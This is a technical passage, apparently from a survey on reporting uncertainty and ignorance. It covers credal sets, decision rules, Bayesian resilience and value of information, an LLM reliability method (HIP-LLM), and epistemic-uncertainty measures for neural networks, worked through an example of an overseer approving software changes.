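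Giving up credal sets would not entirely remove the phenomenon, because a substantially broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence, as Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss*. Bradley and Steele consider changing the updating rule or excluding credal sets that can dilate in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*. Excluding all such sets would be restrictive, since White's example needs only a fair coin and a claim whose truth is unknown.

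### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A single probability and a set of payoffs yield one expected value for each option. A credal set yields a range, so the overseer needs a further rule. Three are common:

- *Maximin* chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- *Maximality*, associated with Walley, rejects an option only if some single alternative is better according to every member of the committee.
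- *E-admissibility*, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one member ranks it best or joint best.

Suppose first that a working change is worth $11,000, an outage costs $10,000 and blocking the change is worth nothing. If both systems report a flat 50%, approval has an expected value of $500 in either case. With A's interval, the expected value is between $479 and $521, so all three rules approve the change. With B's, it is between −$10,000 and $11,000, so maximin blocks the change, while the other two rules permit either choice.

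The rules can also conflict. Suppose engineers propose two fixes for a fault. Exactly one is safe, and nobody has any evidence about which. The company can install only one. It gains $15,000 if it installs the safe fix and loses $10,000 if it installs the unsafe one.

| Option | Range of expected values | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install fix 1 | −$10,000 to $15,000 | No | Permitted | Permitted |
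| Install fix 2 | −$10,000 to $15,000 | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| Install neither | $0 | Chosen | Permitted | No |

Maximality permits doing nothing because no single fix is better than doing nothing under every member. E-admissibility forbids it because, under every member, at least one fix has an expected value of $2,500 or more, though it is not always the same fix.

Maximin accounts for the usual choices of the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment. A $100 bet on red from the unknown urn has a lowest expected value of $0, as does a bet on black, whereas either bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50. Maximality and E-admissibility permit those choices but do not require them.

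None of the rules determines how much B's overseer should pay for ten trials on the test server. The earlier figure of $2,270 assumed a flat prior. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 includes that prior, but it also includes priors that make either an outage or success nearly certain, and under those the trials are worth almost nothing. The interval makes it clear that evidence is missing, but it doesn't give the value of that evidence.

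### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that no rule for choosing with a set of probabilities is acceptable. He describes two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person is told about both bets in advance, then decides on A and immediately afterwards on B, learning nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

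Someone with a single probability p for H should accept the first bet if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so this person should never refuse both bets. If the person instead has an interval of [10%, 80%] for H, the first bet is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing each bet when the person considers it alone. A person can therefore follow either rule at every step, refuse both bets and miss a certain gain of $5.

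Levi accepted this consequence because he saw no obligation to rely on the same committee member in both decisions. Elga found it absurd and looked for a rule that would prevent it. One candidate replaces the interval with its midpoint, here 45%. Both bets then look attractive, but the rule also values a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, even though the interval was adopted because the evidence did not support any exact figure.

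Another candidate rule removes committee members who disagree with the person's last action. Refusing the first bet would then narrow the interval to [60%, 80%] and make the second bet attractive. But under this rule, putting on a raincoat should make people more confident that it will rain.

A person could also plan to accept the second bet after refusing the first, or judge the two refusals together as one irrational sequence. Elga objects that the second bet has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered the first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently after a refusal. This objection may be sound for an ideally rational individual, but it matters less to an organisation. A company that reviews hundreds of changes can adopt a policy based on their combined results and require its overseers to follow it.

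Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes the argument, after correspondence with Seidenfeld and work by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The person has to consider the second bet when deciding on the first. If they refuse the first, they will also refuse the second, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and they will end with $0. If they accept the first, they will also accept the second, because the two together guarantee $5. Since $5 is better than $0, they accept both.

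But looking ahead with maximin also has a drawback, which White's coin illustrates. A bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected value of $2.50 before anyone looks at the label. Once the label is seen, the lowest expected value is −$10, whichever label is showing, so a person who uses maximin would refuse the bet. Knowing this in advance, they would pay up to $2.50 to avoid seeing the label. This is a serious fault in a rule for oversight, because an overseer who followed the rule strictly could have a reason to avoid relevant information about an AI system.

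In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga demands too much and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may permit refusing both bets as long as it does not require it. This defends refusing both bets as rational, but it would not reassure a company that wanted the $5, because the company could still end up with nothing.

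The practical remedy is to consider linked decisions together whenever possible. If the person can accept both bets, just one, or neither, every committee member agrees that "both" beats "neither" by $5, and all three rules exclude "neither". Elga's problem arises because the person decides on the bets one at a time. Overseers who approve software changes individually do the same, and wide intervals could lead them to block two changes whose risks cancel out.

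### Imprecise priors for a language model

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies credal sets to the reliability of large language models, using a method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks. The method groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data-science problems in Python. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not the estimates for other domains.

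An assessor gives ranges for the prior instead of exact values. In one example from the HIP-LLM paper, the assessor expects a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would give. HIP-LLM calculates a posterior distribution for each of many priors within the ranges and reports the envelope around those posteriors.

In a simplified example with a single domain, suppose a model succeeds on 12 of 20 test tasks. With the assessor's ranges, the estimated success rate is between 0.72 and 0.85, so it still depends heavily on the prior. If the model succeeds on 1,200 of 2,000 tasks, the range narrows to between 0.603 and 0.614. A point estimate would not show whether the tests or the assessor's expectations had determined the result. For a job that requires five successes in a row, a success rate between 0.72 and 0.85 gives a wider range, from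 a 19% to a 44% chance of completing the job.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a known overall reliability of 0.5860. The simulation included 1,900 tasks in four subdomains.

| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single flat prior | 0.5733 | [0.5549, 0.5917] |
| HIP-LLM | 0.5713 to 0.5751 | [0.5528, 0.5937] |

The median varies by up to 0.0038 depending on the choice of prior. The 90% interval is about ten times as wide as that range and also includes the uncertainty left by the limited test data. Suppose a company required a median reliability of at least 0.572. The single estimate of 0.5733 would pass, but HIP-LLM's lower median of 0.5713 would not. The assessor would learn that approval depended on the choice of prior, and could either defend that choice or run more tests. The paper recommends the lower median as a worst-case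 estimate for cautious decisions.

"Worst case" covers only the priors the assessor allowed. The true value of 0.5860 lies above the whole range of medians, though inside the 90% interval, so an assessor should not read the range of medians as one that probably contains the truth. The gain over an ordinary Bayesian analysis is also small in this test, because the prior has little influence with 1,900 tasks. Such ranges are also harder to check against outcomes than single probabilities, because a report of [0, 1] can never be wrong.

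The mix of tasks can matter much more than the prior. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), but only 55.2% on RACE-H (high-school reading comprehension). If one task in ten resembles RACE-H and the rest resemble BoolQ, the expected success rate is about 87%. If nine in ten resemble RACE-H, it is about 59%. An assessor who fixes the wrong mix will get a narrow interval around the wrong success rate. HIP-LLM can represent uncertainty about the mix, but its main experiments use fixed proportions taken from the sizes of the test sets.

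The method also assumes that tasks are independent, as when each one starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against applying it to AI agents whose earlier actions affect later ones, unless the assessor counts each whole sequence as a single trial. Counting this way leaves far fewer trials, so the prior has much more influence on the result.

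## Bayesian ways to report ignorance

Imprecise methods use many priors, but many Bayesians think one is enough. They hold that a single probability is all anyone needs to make a decision now, and that ignorance shows in how far that probability would move with more evidence. *In Defense of Probability*, by the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman (1985), argued that certainty factors, belief functions and the other new schemes of the time were therefore unnecessary.

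Cheeseman's example is a black box that prints decimal digits. Before it prints anything, the chance that the first digit will be a 7 is 10%. Suppose it then prints 10,000 digits, and each of the ten appears 1,000 times with no noticeable pattern. The chance that the next digit will be a 7 is still 10%, but further digits can no longer change that estimate much. Its standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.003. Cheeseman concluded that someone who must decide at once needs only the probability, but someone who could get more evidence first also needs a number for how informative that evidence is likely to be.

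*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) uses almost the same example against Cheeseman. A person is equally uncertain about the next toss of an unfamiliar coin and of a coin that has landed heads in half of 1,000,000 tosses, but knows far more about the second coin. Both sides therefore accept that systems like A and B differ, but they disagree about whether ordinary probability is enough to express the difference.

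### A distribution over outage rates

The Bayesian's second number comes from a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over what the probability of an event is. For outages, the usual choice is the Beta distribution behind the figures of subjective logic, with α = r + 1 and β = s + 1 after r outages and s successes. Its mean, m, is the estimate for the next change:

m = α/(α + β)

standard deviation = √(m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1))

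| System | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(501, 501) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.5005 |
| B | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.667 |

Kyburg (2013), in the 1980s paper *Higher Order Probabilities*, explains why only the mean matters for a single choice. The probability a person bets with has to equal the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be correct, or a cunning opponent could exploit the mismatch. Expected values depend only on that average, so combining the two levels of probability into one ordinary distribution doesn't change which choice is best.

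Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually new. The running example supports this, because the difference between the systems appears in their ordinary probabilities when a question concerns several changes. The probability that the next ten changes all cause outages is about 0.1% for A and 9% for B.

### Resilience

Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would barely change it, a term that goes back to Skyrms's *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). A's 50% is resilient against further test results, unlike B's.

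An estimate can have a narrow belief interval without being resilient. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013), also written in the 1980s, describes a defective machine that makes coins, of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, and because the proportions are exact, belief and plausibility are both 50% too. Yet if the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is 99%. If the first two tosses give one head and one tail, the coin must be fair, so the estimate returns to 50% and stays there. The belief interval is [0.5, 0.5] both before the first toss and after these two, but only the later estimate is resilient.

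A probability can be resilient to one kind of evidence but not to another. Seeing the outcomes of ten more comparable changes would move A's estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. But changes that altered a database failed more often than the rest, so learning whether the new change alters one would raise A's estimate by 25 points or lower it by 6.

Taken to the extreme, this reasoning makes every uncertain probability look fragile. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that will ring only if a fair coin lands heads. Listening for it would move the chance of heads to 0 or 1, but knowing about the bell would not make most people trust the 50% any less. Pearl therefore counts the possible causes of the event, and of anything already observed, but not the event's consequences. For example, a coin from a dishonest gambler might have an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing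 heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.045.

That spread follows from the model of how the coin was made, so no one has to judge separately how reliable the 50% is. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) develops the same idea for probabilistic programming languages, which let software derive such spreads from a model automatically. Exact calculation is impractical for large neural networks, so developers often approximate the spread with ensembles of separately trained networks.

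Pearl also separates ignorance from the chance to reduce it. A specialist might give a new patient a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on the rate at the clinic, and want to ask many questions before ordering an invasive examination. If the patient refuses to answer, questions can't change the 10%, but the specialist has no better grounds for the figure than before. Similarly, B is still ignorant if the company has no test server. A report that described only how much the available evidence could change the estimate would make B look like A.

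A report can express resilience by stating how far more evidence would probably move the estimate. A's report could read "50%, and ten test runs would move this by about 0.1 points on average". B's could read "50%, and ten test runs would move this by about 23 points on average". For a one-off event with no possible test runs, the report could state how far the estimate would probably move after a day's research. This keeps the exact figure, unlike a phrase such as "roughly even". It gives only the size of the likely movement, not the direction, because anyone who expects an estimate to rise should raise it now. An auditor could check such statements by having someone do the research in a sample of cases and comparing the actual movements with the predicted ones.

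### The value of information

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after seeing some evidence, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. An overseer should pay for a test if its value exceeds its cost.

Suppose the stakes are the original $10,000 either way, and the overseer can buy one run on the test server. For B, an outage in the test raises the estimated chance of an outage to 2/3, and the overseer blocks the change. A success lowers it to 1/3, and approving is then worth (2/3 − 1/3) × $10,000, or $3,333. The two results are equally likely, so the run is worth $1,667. For A, a success lowers the estimate only to 49.95%, so approving is then worth about $10 and the run about $5. If a run costs $500, the overseer should buy one for B but not for A.

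| What the overseer learns | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Result of one test run | $5 | $1,667 |
| Results of ten test runs | $12 | $2,270 |
| The exact outage rate | $126 | $2,500 |
| Whether this change will cause an outage | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Because the decision starts at break-even, each value is $10,000 times the average movement in the estimate. The last row is the equivalent of Pearl's bell, and it does not distinguish the systems. A's overseer may still have reason to investigate despite the $5 value, because finding out whether the change alters a database is worth $1,000 by the same calculation.

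Evidence is usually worth more when a probability is less resilient, as the online encyclopedia entry *credal resilience* notes, but there are exceptions. If an outage cost only $200, the overseer would approve any change with less than a 98% chance of causing one. Even ten outages in ten runs would raise B's estimate only to 92%, so the runs could not change the decision and would be worth nothing.

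The same method can show whether more thought is worthwhile. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013) gives the example of a person who can win or lose $5,000 by betting on a football team but feels unsure how likely the team is to win. The team's chance depends on whether a star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. Across the eight combinations, the chance of winning ranges from 40% to 70% and averages 53%, so the bet is worth $300. Learning all three facts before deciding whether to bet is worth another $140, because there is a 14% chance of finding the worst combination, in which case the person would avoid a bet with an expected loss of $1,000.

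Heckerman and Jimison then suppose that the person has not yet worked through the combinations and has an hour to decide. The person guesses that an hour's analysis has an even chance of leaving the estimate between 50% and 60%. By their calculation, the analysis is worth about $150 and the hour costs about $50, so a rough guess about how far the estimate might move is enough to justify the work.

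### The Pathfinder comparison

Researchers have seldom compared Bayesian methods with their rivals on a real task. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, did so with Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 130 observable features. Its first version used a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory. When the developers switched to Bayes' theorem without telling the expert who was testing the program, the expert noticed the change and called the result "fantastic."

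For the formal comparison, three methods worked from the same probabilities, all supplied by that expert:

- *Simple Bayes* applied Bayes' theorem on the assumption that features are independent given the disease.
- *Odds-likelihood updating*, a form of certainty factor, also assumed independence given the absence of the disease.
- *Naive Dempster–Shafer*, Heckerman's name for the original method, treated each observation as support for each disease and combined the support with Dempster's rule.

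Heckerman selected 26 difficult cases at random, all with different diagnoses. A junior pathologist recorded the features seen under the microscope. The expert read each list and gave a probability for every disease. The expert then saw the three methods' results in random order, rated how well each matched their beliefs, and gave a second set of probabilities. Heckerman used this second set to find the best diagnosis for each case, taking into account how harmful each possible mistake would be.

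The harm from a misdiagnosis ranged from a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, when a viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease, to possible death, when Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a viral infection. Heckerman measured all the harms in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The results cover 24 cases, with common diseases given more weight in the ratings and losses.

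| Method | Expert's rating (0 to 10) | Cases with the best diagnosis | Average loss from errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

Using the naive method instead of simple Bayes was about as bad for a patient as an extra 1% risk of death. The naive method led to significantly greater losses than the other methods (p = 0.004). The expert's preference for simple Bayes over odds-likelihood updating was less certain (p = 0.07), and the two methods led to equal losses.

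These results are strong evidence against the naive method but weak evidence against belief functions in general. The naive method ignored evidence against a disease, so a disease's score stayed the same even when an observation ruled it out. It also counted the prior probability again with every observation and never assigned mass to a group of diseases. Heckerman described the method as the work of novices and presented it partly as a warning. The expert who supplied the probabilities also supplied the benchmark, and Heckerman cautioned against applying the results to other fields.

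The experiment did not test how well any method reports ignorance. Heckerman rescaled the naive method's scores to add up to 1, so the expert never saw any uncommitted belief. There was also little doubt left to report, because in 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases that were equivalent for treatment and prognosis.

In five cases the expert preferred the odds-likelihood result to the simple Bayes result, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related features as separate evidence and become overconfident. A later version of Pathfinder modelled the links between features. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, reports that the improvement in diagnosis was well worth the extra work of modelling them.

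### Exact numbers without evidence

B's flat distribution implies a 10% chance that the outage rate is below 10%, and a 9% chance that the next ten changes all fail, but B has no evidence for either figure. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) objects that it is strange to be certain about the probability of a distribution while being uncertain about the distribution itself. A small error in a second-order probability can change a decision, as an error in an ordinary probability can. Adding a third level to express doubt about the second begins an endless series. *The Measurement of Belief* describes a similar unease, common even among Bayesians, about always asking for one more decimal place in a prior.

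To avoid the endless series, Heckerman and Jimison propose to stop refining a model when the next step would not be worth the effort. They acknowledge that this works only if people can judge the benefits and drawbacks of the method itself by intuition, an assumption that would need testing.

Cheeseman replies that critics have not shown any harm from starting with a definite prior. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6 for a normal die, and also for a loaded die if nobody knows which number it favours. Many throws of the loaded die will change the estimate, but the first estimate was not wrong, because a probability describes what someone knew at the time.

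This is a good defence of the estimate for the next throw, but it does not determine how much to pay for a test. All four priors in the table below give B an estimate of 50%.

| Prior | Estimate after one outage | Estimate after ten outages | Value of one test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 75% | 95% | $2,500 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 67% | 92% | $1,667 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 55% | 75% | $455 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 50.5% | 55% | $50 |

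If a run costs $500, the overseer should buy one under the first two priors but not under the others. For A, a run is worth about $5 under all four priors. Priors matter little once there is plenty of data, as Cheeseman said, but an overseer most needs a report of ignorance when data are scarce.

A second-order distribution also does not show how well supported it is. Suppose a third system has no record of the new kind of change but has good records of 1,000 other kinds, whose outage rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Its distribution for the new kind would be as flat as B's, and both distributions would imply that a test run is worth about $1,667. The third system has evidence for its distribution, whereas B's designers assumed theirs. An overseer who saw only the distributions could not tell these two systems apart, which is the same kind of problem as telling A from B. A flat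 distribution can represent ignorance of the outage rate, but the overseer still needs to know whether it came from data or from a convention.

### Checking several priors

In robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst repeats a calculation with a range of reasonable priors and reports how much the conclusion changes. With the four priors above, a test run for B is worth between $50 and $2,500, depending on the prior. If a run costs $40, the overseer should buy it whichever prior is right. If it costs $500, the answer depends on the prior, so the overseer knows to ask what supports the choice of prior.

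A set of priors is a kind of credal set, but many Bayesians interpret it differently from Walley. Heckerman and Jimison describe an approach that assumes each probability has an exact value, which the assessor has only narrowed to a range. If the chance of a first event is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of a second given the first is between 0.3 and 0.8, then the chance of both is between 0.12 and 0.48. On this view, more careful thought should eventually reduce the range to a single number. For Walley, a range could be the right final answer when the evidence supports nothing narrower.

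Ranges are simpler to provide than full distributions because each needs only two numbers. But according to Heckerman and Jimison, they do not show clearly how strongly a decision depends on each input, so they give little guidance about where more work would be worthwhile. In B's case, a range of $50 to $2,500 does not show whether the low or the high values deserve more weight. An overseer who instead sees the value under each named prior can at least judge which assumptions are plausible.

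### Possibilities outside the model

A Bayesian model spreads its probability over the possibilities it contains. Dubois and Prade give a horse-race version of Keynes's puzzle about countries. Someone who knows nothing about the race assigns a probability of 1/2 to "horse 4 will win" and also to "an even-numbered horse will win", which leaves 0 for the other even-numbered horses.

The standard reply is to find out how many horses are running before assigning any probabilities. Cheeseman argued more generally that in real problems, the right way to divide the possibilities is clear from the context. If we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, we should give equal areas of sea equal probabilities. An eavesdropper who then hears the captain being ordered to a particular latitude, but cannot make out which, should give equal probabilities to the latitudes instead. This works for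 the ship and the horses, but Dubois and Prade point out that builders of expert systems often do not know all the alternatives in advance.

Designers can add a category such as "all other possibilities", which could provide a useful warning even though Dubois and Prade doubt that anyone can justify a probability for it, and the principle of indifference is especially unconvincing here. Heckerman dropped two of the 26 Pathfinder cases because the expert found the lists of features confusing, and because simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of 0. If the system had included a category for unlisted diseases, even with a tiny prior, Bayes' theorem would have moved all the probability there, provided the category gave the observed features a nonzero probability. The overseer would then know that something was wrong, although the cause might be a recording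 error rather than an unlisted disease.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that language models may be less limited in this respect, because they give some probability to every possible sequence of words. A failure that nobody has thought of would then be a rare event within the model rather than one missing from it. But the probability of a piece of text is different from the probability of what it describes. A model may rarely generate a description of a common failure because people seldom write about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that the problem of choosing priors for matters beyond a language model's knowledge is still unsolved.

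## Estimating ignorance in neural networks

System A's designers can count the past changes behind its 50%, but the designers of a neural network usually have no such count. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Every example may affect every later output, so a report of 50% looks the same whether the training data contained a thousand similar changes or none. To tell these cases apart, researchers try to obtain a second-order distribution for each input. They then divide the uncertainty into an aleatoric part, due to chance, and an epistemic part, due to missing knowledge.

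### The entropy split

The second-order distribution usually comes from a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights and draws approximate samples from the posterior, each of which gives a prediction. To build an ensemble, designers train several networks on the same data from different random initial weights and treat the spread of their predictions as the distribution. Ensembles usually have only five to ten members because training takes a lot of computation, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

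The standard way to divide the uncertainty uses Shannon entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. A probability of 10% or 90% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
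2. Take the entropy of each member's probability and average the results. This is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew which member was right.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference, which information theorists call mutual information, is the epistemic part.

In short:

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

Suppose one network gives a software change a 10% chance of causing an outage and another gives it 90%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic. If both networks had given 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would count as aleatoric.

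For a full second-order distribution, the second step averages over every possible outage rate. The estimate for the next change is 50% in all four cases below.

| Belief about the outage rate | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 outages in 1,000 changes | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| B: every rate equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 10% or 90%, equally likely | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
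| Either 0 or 100%, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The split separates A from B, but it still attributes 72% of B's uncertainty to chance, even though B has no evidence. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a flat distribution, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, should get the highest epistemic score. They also object to the aleatoric figure. If B knows nothing about the outage rate, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is only an average over rates that B has no reason to consider equally likely.

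Mutual information correctly measures only how much someone would expect to learn about the next outcome by discovering the exact outage rate. For B that amount is modest, because most rates would leave the outcome in doubt. Similarly, in the earlier example, knowing the exact rate was worth $2,500 to B's overseer, while knowing the outcome itself was worth $5,000. The labels are dangerous because an overseer who reads that 72% of the uncertainty is "irreducible" may decide against test runs that would be well worth their cost.

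Small ensembles lower the figure further. If five networks' predictions were random draws from B's flat distribution, the three steps would give an epistemic part of about 0.23 bits on average, because five draws miss some of the spread.

Other single-number summaries have similar faults. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out that the variance of a second-order distribution is not highest when the distribution is flat. Its entropy is, but entropy ignores where the probability lies. A belief that the outage rate is between 25% and 75% has the same entropy as a belief that it is outside that range, although the two would lead an overseer to expect very different things.

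### Scores for credal sets

A credal set avoids the flat prior. One common measure of its epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. B's interval of [0, 1] includes 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0, which has an entropy of 0 bits. The difference is 1 bit, so by this measure all of B's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For A's interval of [0.499, 0.501], the difference is about 0.000003 bits.

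That works well for the running example but poorly elsewhere. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) object that the difference has no clear meaning because it is only what remains after a subtraction. They propose measuring distances between distributions instead. When there are two possible answers, their epistemic score is half the width of the probability interval.

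| Interval for an outage | Highest minus lowest entropy | Half the width |
|---|---|---|
| A: [0.499, 0.501] | 0.000003 | 0.001 |
| B: [0, 1] | 1 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1 | 0.25 |
| [0.40, 0.60] | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| [0.05, 0.25] | 0.52 | 0.10 |

If B's overseer learned that the outage rate could not exceed 50%, the distance score would halve but the entropy difference would not change. The last two intervals are equally wide, but the entropy difference is 18 times as large for the second because entropy changes faster near 0% than near 50%.

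González-García and colleagues report aleatoric uncertainty as a range for the probability that the best guess is wrong. This range is 49.9% to 50% for A and 0 to 50% for B. For B, a range is a more honest report than the standard split's single figure of 0.72 bits, which implies that we know how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

To test the measures, they built credal sets from ensembles, using the lowest and highest member predictions as bounds. They rejected the inputs with the highest scores and recorded the accuracy on the rest. The figures below summarise accuracy over all rejection rates as a percentage, averaged over datasets. The generalised Hartley measure is an older method that weights sets of answers by their size. With two possible answers, it equals the width of the interval between the bounds.

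| Epistemic measure | 59 datasets with up to 10 classes | Computing time | 5 datasets with more than 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest entropy | 79.5 | 9.3 s | 84.5 |
| Generalised Hartley | 87.1 | 8.7 s | Not reported |
| Distance-based | 86.8 | 0.004 s | 89.8 |

The distance-based score roughly matched the Hartley measure with a tiny fraction of the computation, and both did better than the entropy difference. But the aleatoric score from the same study reached 89.2 on the first group of datasets, higher than any epistemic score. Networks make many mistakes on noisy inputs of a familiar kind, so a score can predict errors well without being a good measure of ignorance.

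The results also depend on which networks are in the ensemble. If three networks give 40%, 50% and 60%, the interval is [0.4, 0.6], and adding a faulty network that gives 95% widens it to [0.4, 0.95]. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to a single bad network. If every network gives 50%, the interval shrinks to a point, whether or not any evidence supports that figure.

Shireen Manchingal, Fabio Cuzzolin and colleagues developed random-set networks, which are based on belief functions and assign belief to selected sets of classes as well as to single classes. However, a training label is normally a single class, so it does not show how much belief a larger set should receive.

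### Evidential deep learning

In 2018 Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir proposed evidential deep learning, which needs less computation because it uses only one network and one calculation per input. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each answer, which works like a count of past cases. The formulas of subjective logic then turn the evidence into belief and uncommitted mass, using the number of possible answers in place of the constant 2 (Liu, Gao and colleagues, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, 2026). Each answer's Dirichlet parameter is its evidence plus 1. An output of 500 for "outage" and 500 for "no outage" reproduces A's report, and an output of 0 for both reproduces B's.

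The difficulty is that nobody can tell the network during training how much evidence it should report. Each training example records only whether a change caused an outage. Suppose half of all changes of some kind do, and the training formula penalises a prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. There are two ways to apply the penalty to a second-order distribution:

- *Average first.* The formula reduces the distribution to a single probability and penalises that. A's and B's distributions both give 50%, so both incur a penalty of 1 bit per example, and training has no reason to prefer either.
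- *Penalise first.* The formula finds the penalty for every possible outage rate and averages the penalties. B's flat distribution incurs 1.44 bits and a distribution concentrated entirely on 50% incurs 1 bit, so training favours the concentrated one, however few examples there are.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* In the first case, many different amounts of evidence fit the data equally well. In the second, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the penalty by reporting no uncertainty about the probability.

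Designers prevent this by adding a second penalty for departing from a flat distribution, and they choose its strength, λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a network would then learn under ideal conditions. For a broad family of training formulas, the parameter for each answer approaches 1 + p/λ, where p is the answer's true probability. The total evidence is therefore 1/λ. For changes that fail half the time, the reports would be:

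| Strength of the penalty, λ | Number of cases reported | Interval for an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | [0.417, 0.583] |
| 0.01 | 100 | [0.490, 0.510] |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | [0.499, 0.501] |

The last row is identical to A's report, but its 1,000 "cases" come from a setting the designer chose. Sensoy's original formula also has a fixed target, though a less simple one. Shen and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, while the epistemic score stayed almost constant. The aleatoric score changed with λ, although the amount of chance in the data did not depend on λ.

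Inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as B's, are a separate problem. The training formula sets no target for them, so the network's output could be almost anything. Some designers therefore train the network to give flat distributions for examples from outside the main dataset. Others add a model of how densely the training data cover each region. Neither technique gave a clear advantage in Shen and colleagues' tests on real images.

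### The dispute over the critics' proofs

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) began the theoretical criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They argued that epistemic uncertainty has no true value in the data for a network to learn, because it is a property of the learner. They also required that expected uncertainty fall as data accumulate and that the second-order distribution eventually shrink to a single point. According to their theorems, training violates the first requirement if the second penalty is absent or too weak, and violates the second requirement if that penalty is too strong.

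Shen and colleagues found errors in the proofs of the last two theorems. Both proofs assign an entropy of 0 to a continuous distribution that has shrunk to a point, but the correct value is minus infinity. With the correct value, the claim about weak penalties no longer holds. The claim about strong penalties becomes more general, because Shen's formula implies that the distribution never shrinks to a point when λ is positive. The correction therefore strengthens the overall case against the method, even though it removes one of the original arguments.

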